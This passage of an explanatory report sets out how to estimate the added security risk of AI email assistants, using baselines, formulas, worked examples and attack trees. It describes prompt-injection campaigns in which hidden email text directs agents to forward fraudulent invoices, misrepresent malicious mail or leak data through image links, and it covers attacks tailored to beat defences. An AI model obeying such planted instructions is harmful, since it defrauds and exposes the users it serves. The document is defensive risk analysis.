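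Two studies each tested people and agents on the same dark patterns, and they reached different conclusions. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), the designs worked on people 31% to 33% of the time and on agents more than 70% of the time. In *SusBench* (2025), people avoided 67.5% of the designs and the best agent avoided 68.3%. People fell for about a third of the designs in both studies, so the results differ almost entirely in how the agents did. *SusBench* had only 29 human participants, and the two studies used different designs and agents, so neither result settles how a mail assistant compares with its user.

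Marginal risk also depends on what the attacker wants, so even a perfect comparison of failure rates would not be enough to measure it. If each employee independently has a 4.2% chance of falling for an email, a criminal who needs just one employee's password can email 50 employees and have an 88% chance of fooling at least one, so the assistants add little risk. But a criminal who needs a contract from one particular mailbox has only a 4.2% chance without the assistant. If that user's assistant fails 10% of the time, the risk more than doubles.

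Fifty copies of an assistant are also less independent than 50 people. An email that fools one copy will probably fool many of the others, and criminals can test emails on their own copy before sending them.

### Emails written for two readers

Criminals were already running large fraud campaigns without using their victims' AI assistants. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails to accounts-payable staff. The senders impersonated the companies' chief executives and asked for a payment of nearly $50,000. The emails included an invented invoice and a forwarded conversation with ServiceNow, a software company, and showed signs that the senders had written them with generative AI.

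A month later, Sublime Security, which sells email protection, saw a similar fraud that also targeted AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers under the names of their companies' founders or chief executives. Hidden text instructed any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its invoice to an address at the same company, apparently to reach accounts payable.

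The fraudster could have emailed accounts payable directly, so the agent would not have given access to a new department. But through the agent, the invoice would have come from the controller's own account, which would have made it more convincing. The marginal risk is the increase in the chance that someone pays, and nobody has published a figure for that. In Sublime's tests, some models ignored the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary and some recommended reporting the email. Trent does not describe any resulting payment.

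The emails that Barracuda found in October used an assistant differently. According to Mascellino, the visible text offered the user a password-protected attachment that would lead to stolen credentials or malware, while hidden text could get an assistant to describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Another email Barracuda described could make the assistant's summary include a false request to change a supplier's payment details. In both cases a person would still have to act, but on the advice of an assistant they had reason to trust.

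For such emails, the useful comparison is between a user with an assistant and a user without one, not between the assistant and the user. The assistant may present some fraudulent emails as genuine and catch others, and whether it helps overall depends partly on how much the user relies on its summaries. None of the benchmarks above tested a person and an assistant together.

These campaigns are early evidence of criminal interest, but they don't show how common it is. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was. Two Sublime researchers, Bertiger and Wescott, write that injections against agents that manage mailboxes are mostly proofs of concept and will stay rare until such agents are common. In the email that Sublime examines, fewer than 1% of injections take the dramatic form that makes headlines. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI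 email agents and tools* describes email injection as a fairly new kind of attack that is still changing quickly.

### The attacker's easiest alternative

Researchers in computer vision had a similar argument several years earlier. Many studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a program misclassify them, often through changes too small for a person to notice. A popular example was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. In their 2018 paper *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked which real attackers would need to make such small changes.

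Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. The wind can knock it over too, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to specify what an attacker was trying to do and what else the attacker could try. Their argument allows for attackers who face limits, such as a pirate who has to keep a film watchable while getting it past a copyright filter.

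For the mail assistant, this means comparing an injection with the best phishing email the same stranger could have sent instead. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that planted instructions succeeded between 9.5% and 66.2% of the time, depending on the model and software, in tests that included redirecting confidential legal emails. No person would obey text they couldn't see, but the success rate to compare with isn't zero, because a stranger who could only target people would send something else.

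Blocking an injection can be worthwhile even if attackers then go back to phishing, though security teams sometimes argue that there is little point. The baseline already includes the risk from phishing. If injection gave attackers a better chance of getting the contract than phishing does, blocking it removes that added risk. The repair is worthwhile for that reason, even though it can't make the company safer than it was before it had an assistant.

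Closing a route just diverts attackers when the same people can use another that is about as easy, as likely to work and as damaging. For example, Copilot can leak data in several ways, so a stranger who could no longer use an image might use a generated file. Closing a route reduces harm when the next-best one takes more effort, works less often, yields less or requires access that most attackers lack. A stranger who can no longer run code on a build server by opening a GitHub issue would have to compromise a maintainer instead, and few people with GitHub accounts could do that.

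Bertiger and Wescott suggest that diversion has already happened in email. The most common hidden text they see is harmless padding, such as a real newsletter or a passage from a romance novel, meant to make an AI filter classify a malicious message as safe. They think attackers may use padding because developers already defend their agents against direct commands, though this is hard to be sure of because criminals have always wanted to get past spam filters. If they are right, the change is probably an improvement, because an email that gets past the filter still has to fool its reader.

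Securing one company's assistant may also shift the loss to another company, because criminals who send a million emails don't care which company pays. The first company's marginal risk still falls, because it counts only that company's own expected harm. But Kapoor and colleagues were assessing risk to society, which includes attacks that move to another company.

Marginal reasoning has a more serious problem when several routes work equally well. If an assistant can leak a contract through either an image or a generated file, and both routes work every time, closing only one of them changes nothing. A reviewer who considers each route separately could conclude that neither adds any risk, even though together they let the stranger take the contract.

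The arithmetic is correct in each case, but someone deciding whether to use the assistant should instead compare having the assistant, with all its routes, to having no assistant. Comparing one route at a time is useful for deciding what to repair first, and it correctly shows that the first repair will achieve little unless the second follows.

### When the old security was poor

A baseline can make an assistant look safe just because existing security is poor, and the worse that security is, the safer the assistant looks. For example, everyone in an office might know the password to the director's mailbox. If a new assistant also lets any employee read the director's mail, premise 3 of the argument from equivalent access holds, because they could all read it before.

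The result can also reverse without any change to the assistant. If the director chooses a private password, the assistant becomes the only way for employees to read the mail, and its marginal risk jumps. Whoever approved the assistant based on the old figures may not think to reassess it. A supplier could use its customers' bad security habits as an excuse for selling an insecure product.

The original result was still right as advice to that office on that day. Removing the assistant while everyone still knew the password would have protected nothing, and the director should have changed the password first. A low marginal risk can help decide what to fix first, but it doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable.

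The 2024 procedure can answer the rest of the objection, because Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines as well as with the status quo. The office can estimate the assistant's risk twice, once with the office's present security and once with the security it ought to have. If the second estimate is much higher, the office should fix the assistant before the password or at the same time. A supplier needs the second estimate even more, because some of its customers choose good passwords.

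A hypothetical baseline can also mislead by being too safe. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe just because its developer controls access, since its safeguards also fail. Judging the mail assistant against an imaginary user who never opens a suspicious attachment would be equally unfair.

### Many small additions

The last difficulty is that the baseline changes if each version of a system is compared only with the one before. A company might start with an assistant that only summarises mail, then let it draft replies, then send them, and later connect it to the payment system. Each addition may seem minor compared with the previous version. After three years, the assistant can do things that nobody would have approved all at once, and nobody has compared it with having no assistant since the project began.

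Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem for open models. Citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they warn that successive releases can each seem acceptable but together add substantial risk. Their own scale partly has the same problem because it compares open models with the best closed ones. As closed models improve, a more capable open model can count as "well below the frontier" and qualify for lighter checks. However, the framework also sets fixed "red lines", for example on biological threats. If a model crosses one, the developer should suspend the release regardless of what other models can do.

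Marginal reasoning doesn't inherently lose track of the total. Let *R*₀ be the expected harm with no assistant, and *R*₁ to *R*ₙ the expected harm with each successive version, all measured under the same outside conditions. Then

*R*ₙ − *R*₀ = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁).

If someone records every increment, the increments add up exactly to the total. Reviewers miss that total when they treat every increment below some threshold as zero. A company that ignores any increase of less than $10,000 a year could approve ten such increases and be nearly $100,000 a year worse off.

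The risk also often grows unevenly from one version to the next. Most of the risk of theft appears in one step, when the company lets an assistant that already reads the mail send messages too. A careful comparison with the previous version should detect this increase, but reviewers will miss it if they consider the new permission in isolation, since every employee can send email.

One remedy is to keep the original baseline alongside the latest one, and to limit the total increase as well as the increase at each step. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of cumulative trends for the same reason. But the original baseline becomes harder to use over time, because phishing changes and the employees who once processed invoices by hand move to other jobs.

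Which comparison matters usually depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to let its assistant send mail should compare the assistant with and without that permission. When the company decides whether to renew the assistant's contract, the alternative is running the office without an assistant today, including the cost of hiring people to read the mail and the chance that they will fall for current phishing.

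## Estimating the added risk

Once a company has chosen a baseline, it can estimate the marginal risk of its mail assistant. The estimate will be rough, since nobody knows how many strangers will write emails aimed at the assistant next year. But to make it, the company has to specify which attackers it is worried about, and it will usually find that a few inputs affect the estimate far more than the others.

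The procedure has six steps.

1. List the classes of attacker by starting access, from malware that already runs on the machine down to strangers who can only send text.
2. Count who is in each class. Perhaps 300 colleagues can share a document with the user, while anyone in the world can send an email.
3. Trace each class's routes to the harm, with the agent and without it.
4. Estimate how many attempts each class makes in a year, how often they succeed with and without the agent, and what a success costs.
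5. Subtract the expected loss without the agent from the expected loss with it.
6. Vary the uncertain inputs and see how far the answer moves.

Each incident should go in only one class. If a stranger's email tricks the user into installing malware, and the malware then uses the assistant to commit a theft, a company could count the theft under either strangers or malware. Counting it under both would overstate the risk.

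The argument from equivalent access belongs in the third step, where it may show that a class of attackers adds nothing to the total.

### The formula

For each class, let *N* be the number of attempts a year, *p*₀ the chance that an attempt succeeds without the agent, *p*₁ the chance that it succeeds with the agent, and *L* the loss from one success. The marginal risk is the sum over all classes:

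Δ*R* = Σ *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*

This assumes that the agent changes only the chance of success. It might also raise the loss per incident from *L* to *L*₁, for instance by helping malware find the most valuable documents. The higher loss applies to every successful attack, including those that would have succeeded anyway, so the company should add another term:

Σ *N* × *p*₁ × (*L*₁ − *L*)

If the agent makes attacks so cheap that criminals attempt more of them, *N* changes too. The simplest method is then to calculate the total expected loss with and without the agent and take the difference.

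### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Strangers make 200 attempts a year to get a confidential document out of the company. Without the assistant, 0.1% of them succeed because a person falls for the email. The assistant opens another route, which works 0.5% of the time regardless of whether the email also fools a person. An attempt succeeds if either route works, so its chance of success with the assistant is

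0.1% + 0.5% − (0.1% × 0.5%) = 0.5995%.

The subtraction avoids counting an email twice if it fools both the person and the assistant.

Malware gets onto an employee's machine twice a year. It steals a document 90% of the time without the assistant and 92% of the time with it. Each theft, by anyone, costs $100,000.

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Expected loss without the assistant | Expected loss with it | Added by the assistant |
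|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 200 | $20,000 | $119,900 | $99,900 |
| Malware | 2 | $180,000 | $184,000 | $4,000 |

Malware causes most of the loss with or without the assistant, but strangers account for 96% of the increase. Halving the number of infections would save $92,000 a year with the assistant in place, so it may well be worth doing. But nearly all of that saving comes from losses the company already had before it bought the assistant, so the figure is of little use in judging whether the assistant is safe.

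Suppose the company now lets the assistant write only to people the user has written to before, and this cuts the risk through the assistant from 0.5% to 0.05%. Strangers then add about $9,990 a year. The limit saves roughly $89,900 a year, which the company can compare with the time its employees lose approving new recipients.

The $4,000 estimate for malware is less certain than it looks, because it assumes the average loss stays at $100,000. If the assistant also led the malware to slightly more valuable documents, raising the average loss to $110,000, the added risk would grow by 2 × 92% × $10,000, or $18,400. For attackers who nearly always succeed anyway, a change in what they take can matter much more than a change in their success rate.

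### When the same emails fool both

The example assumes that the two routes are independent, but they may not be, because a stranger who writes convincingly for people may also write convincingly for models. If every email that fooled a person also fooled the assistant, the combined chance of success would be 0.5% and the assistant would add $80,000 a year. If no email fooled both, it would add $100,000. The assumption makes little difference here because the assistant's route is much more likely to work than the human one.

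The overlap between emails that work on the assistant and emails that fool the user matters more after the company limits outbound messages. Attacks through the assistant then succeed half as often as attacks through the user. If every email that works on the assistant would also have fooled the user, the assistant adds no risk.

The assistant may also change how often people fall for fraud. Suppose it flags suspicious messages well enough to halve the human rate to 0.05%. If outbound messages are limited, the total chance of success is then almost the same as without the assistant, and the added risk from strangers is about zero. Without the limit, the same improvement reduces the added risk only from $99,900 to about $90,000.

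### Repeated attempts

If each of *k* attempts has an independent chance *q* of getting through the assistant, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and 63% after 200. At 200 attempts a year, attackers would succeed once a year on average, but some years will have several successes and others none.

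The formula for marginal risk counts a $100,000 loss for each success, which is correct if every theft takes a different document. If all 200 attempts target the same contract, and stealing it again does no further harm, the expected loss is $100,000 times the chance of at least one success in the year. That chance is 18% without the assistant and 70% with it, so the added loss is about $51,800, roughly half the earlier figure.

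Real attempts are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 from Shade, a tool made by the security company Gray Swan that adapts its attacks to the target. Against a coding agent, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The independence formula is therefore roughly right for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the risk for a hundred, probably because some tasks are far harder to attack than others, and extra attempts on the hard ones add little to the success rate.

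Dependence can also make a bad year much worse. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 200 chance that criminals find an email that works on the assistant every time, and that otherwise nothing works. The expected loss is still one document, or $100,000, a year, the same as with independent attempts. But the company loses nothing in most years, and loses 200 documents and $20 million in a year when criminals find such an email. A company that could absorb a $100,000 loss each year might not survive losing $20 million in one year.

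### Measured injection rates

Tests of models give a starting point for *q* if it is clear what each test counted. Claude Opus 5's 2.0%, from July 2026, was the attack success rate after 15 attempts, not the chance that a single email would succeed. The rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 0.13% to 2%, depending on how much the attempts had in common. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 5.5% on the same test, which Gray Swan ran.

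Success rates also vary with what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, and on 2.09% after Anthropic turned on additional safeguards. For the browser agent, the figure before safeguards was 31%. A company that used the coding test's *q* for a browser agent would start with a number several times too low.

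Opus 5's perfect score in 129 browser scenarios is a large improvement, but it can't show that the true failure rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, a failure rate of 2.3% would produce a perfect score one time in twenty.

The company also has to allow for strangers whose emails contain no instructions for the assistant. If a quarter of the 200 emails contain planted instructions, and 2% of those get a document out, the rate over all 200 is the 0.5% in the example. That rate rises as more criminals plant instructions, even if the model stays the same.

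### Why a fixed test understates a determined attacker

In a fixed test, the researchers choose the attacks before they see the defence. A real attacker can study the defence, revise a failed email and send only the version that works. The average success rate over many prepared attacks may therefore be low even when one of them nearly always succeeds, and criminals will use that one.

Narisetty and colleagues cite an experiment in which Nasr and others tested twelve published defences that worked by training the model or screening its text. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but when the researchers designed attacks against each defence, most failed more than 90% of the time. CAISI's hijacking tests showed the same effect on a smaller scale, with attacks written for one model doing far better than ready-made ones.

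Controls outside the model may hold up better. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed rules, on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. These results are encouraging but limited, because the researchers tried only one handwritten template for the adapted attack and did not use stronger methods that search for a working attack automatically. An attacker facing such rules has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, rather than word an email so that a filter misses it.

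An estimate can allow for determined attackers by splitting the strangers into two groups. Suppose 190 of the 200 attempts are mass mailings that succeed 0.1% of the time, and the other ten come from people who have practised on their own copy of the assistant and succeed 10% of the time. The added risk is then about $118,900 a year, and the ten practised attempts account for 84% of it. A company with such attackers would learn more from testing its assistant with an adaptive tool than from refining its count of ordinary spam.

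### Risk budgets for agents

The company can also try to lower *q* by giving the agent a risk budget. The idea of measuring the risk of each access and capping the total goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, the maker of Comet, apply it to agents in *RATION* (2026).

RATION prepares a set of rules before each task. Some, such as the address to write to or the most the agent may spend, come from the user's request. Others, based on records of similar tasks, specify which tools the agent may use and set thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs.

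A separate program then checks every tool call and blocks any that breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool outside the list. When the agent goes over a threshold, the program holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half so that it doesn't interrupt at every step. The running totals can catch attacks that a check on single actions would miss, such as one that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly until nobody can use it.

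On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION reduced the average attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% without reducing the number of user tasks that agents completed. On the other three, attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. If RATION cut the mail assistant's *q* by the same proportion as on DTap, strangers would add about $42,600 a year instead of $99,900. It might not, because DTap's tasks and attacks differ from the company's.

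RATION calculates "risk" by adding up calls and text, without estimating what a stolen document is worth. Sending a contract to a stranger takes only one message, which is well within an assistant's normal activity, so the thresholds would probably not stop it. A rule naming the permitted recipient would stop it, but only if the user had specified one.

### An attack surface metric

Many companies have no figures for attempts or success rates. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing proposed a way to compare systems without them in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They count three kinds of resource that an attacker could use to get data into a system or out of it: methods (pieces of code that take in or send out data), channels such as network connections, and untrusted data items such as files that the system reads. Each resource gets a ratio:

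damage potential ÷ effort

A method's damage potential is the privilege it runs with, and the effort is the access an attacker needs to use it. The analyst assigns numbers to both, then adds up the ratios of damage potential to effort to get one total for each of the three kinds of resource.

The metric rises when an agent begins to read strangers' email. Suppose an analyst assigns a value of 3 to a user's privileges, 3 to the access of a logged-in user, and 1 to the access of a stranger. A tool that runs with the user's privileges and responds only to the user scores 3 ÷ 3 = 1. If a stranger's email can reach the same tool through the agent, the tool scores 3 ÷ 1 = 3. The total for an assistant with ten such tools goes from 10 to 30, even though the tools themselves haven't changed.

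But the totals depend on the numbers the analyst picks, and they don't account for how often an attack works. A model that follows half of all planted instructions gets the same score as one that follows one in a thousand. The metric can't be converted into dollars, but it is useful for comparing two designs of the same assistant, where most of the other inputs stay the same.

### What "privileges required" captures

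CVSS, the scoring system used to rate EchoLeak 9.3, accounts for an attacker's starting access with a rating called "privileges required". In version 3.1, the rating is None if the attacker needs no account on the vulnerable system, Low if they need an ordinary user's privileges, and High if they need something like an administrator's. With its other ratings unchanged, EchoLeak's score would fall to 8.5 if the attacker needed an ordinary account, and to 7.6 if they needed an administrator's.

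Those differences are small compared with the change in how many people could attack. If EchoLeak had required an account at the company, only a few hundred or a few thousand people could have tried it. The score falls by 9%, but *N* in the formula would probably fall by far more.

CVSS accounts for some of the access that an attacker already has. Under the version 3.1 specification, assessors count only the increase in access that an attack gives. If an attacker must already be able to read a file, and the attack lets them change it too, the assessor rates the harm to the file's integrity but not to its confidentiality. This rule applies premise 3 of the argument from equivalent access. However, it covers only the privileges that the attack requires, so the score doesn't account for other ways to cause the same harm, such as a phishing email that would have obtained the same contract.

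### Attack trees for OpenClaw

An attack tree starts from a harm and works backwards to the ways of causing it. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) combines such trees with ratings of Low, Moderate and High, and tries the method on OpenClaw. The imagined user is a developer who runs a small booking website and lets OpenClaw answer customers' emails. The agent can also run commands and query the site's live database.

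The analyst first asks how bad it would be if someone stole, changed or blocked each asset. Each serious harm goes at the top of a tree, above the events that must all happen to cause it. To steal customer records, for example, an attacker must take control of the model and also get the data out. Beneath each event are the specific methods an attacker could use to bring it about. The analyst rates each method by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill the method requires, and by judging how likely the method is to get past the existing controls.

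Attackers will choose the easiest way to meet each requirement, so each requirement takes the highest likelihood rating among its options. Since all the requirements must be met for the harm to occur, the harm takes the lowest of those ratings. A table then combines this likelihood with impact to give a score from 1 to 9.

The risk of a malicious customer stealing other customers' records by emailing instructions to the agent scored 9 (Very High). Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access didn't lower the score, because the agent could still email the data or put it in the address of an image in its chat reply. The score fell to 3 (Moderate) only after the developer both restricted whom the agent could email and removed suspicious links from its replies. The rating for taking control of the model stayed High throughout, because the agent's job is to read customers'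 emails.

This affects the $9,990 in the worked example, because a limit on outbound messages reduces the risk through the assistant to a tenth only if the company has closed the other ways for data to leave. The attacker in this case is also a customer, and the agent has to be able to answer customers. If the list of permitted recipients contains every customer's address, the agent could send the stolen records directly to the attacker.

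Van hamme and colleagues also rate a risk that involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that cancels the paid ones too. Giving the agent a read-only role in the database cut this risk from High (6) to Moderate (3), but it also stopped the agent from making any changes for the developer, including correct ones.

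The ratings are expert judgements, and the scores are ranks, so a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean the expected loss fell by two-thirds. MATRA also doesn't subtract a baseline. An analyst could add one by drawing another tree for a developer who answers the email personally, and whom the customer would have to persuade to hand over the records. But the scale is too coarse to show much of the difference. Any harm with a High impact scores at least 3, however unlikely, so the guarded agent and the developer working alone would probably get the same score.

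### Working with uncertain numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does subtract a baseline, and gives the result in dollars. But it covers criminals and spies who use AI to attack, whereas the mail assistant belongs to the victim, so a company can't use the paper's figure as its own. The paper's baseline also assumes attackers who get no real help from AI, while the mail assistant's baseline includes criminals who already use AI to write phishing emails.

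Their method is still a good model for the company's estimate. They built nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state, and broke each into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They split the chance of success into steps that must all work. Where any of several techniques would do, they combined them using the worked example's rule for independent routes. They treated separately the case where an attacker can try only one technique. That case would apply to a stranger who must write either for the person or for the assistant.

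Experts gave a best guess and a range for each input. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew a value for every input from these ranges and calculated the total loss. This produced a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure. With the AI of late 2025, expected losses were higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and their results show why. Nine human experts estimated one ransomware scenario, and language models playing experts estimated all nine scenarios. For the scenario both groups estimated, the humans predicted a much larger increase than the models did, in places more than ten times larger. One human expert's estimate for an attacker with AI was a third of the baseline value, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. AI seemed to reduce the risk in two scenarios,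 which may be partly because the models tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had.

In the humans' results, the average loss was also higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values, because a few very bad outcomes pulled it up. Expected harm has to include those outcomes, but an estimate built only from typical values would have left them out.

Even a simple table shows which inputs matter in the mail assistant example. Each row changes only one input from the original.

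| Input | Low value | Added by strangers | High value | Added by strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50 | $25,000 | 1,000 | $499,500 |
| Success through the assistant | 0.1% | $20,000 | 2% | $399,600 |
| Loss per theft | $20,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 | $499,500 |
| Success through people | 0.02% | $100,000 | 1% | $99,000 |

Even a fiftyfold change in the human success rate hardly affects the estimate of added risk, but only if the assistant adds a separate route for attackers and leaves the human route unchanged. If the assistant replaced the person who read the mail, the human success rate would matter as much as the assistant's.

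The added risk from strangers would be about $1,000 a year if the other three inputs were all at their low values, and about $10 million if all were at their high values. The company may not need to narrow this range. Suppose that limiting outbound messages costs $5,000 a year in lost time and removes nine-tenths of the added risk from strangers. The limit pays for itself if that risk is more than about $5,600 a year. This is still true if any one of the three inputs is at its low value, but not if two are, so the company only has to judge whether it has been too pessimistic about two inputs at once.
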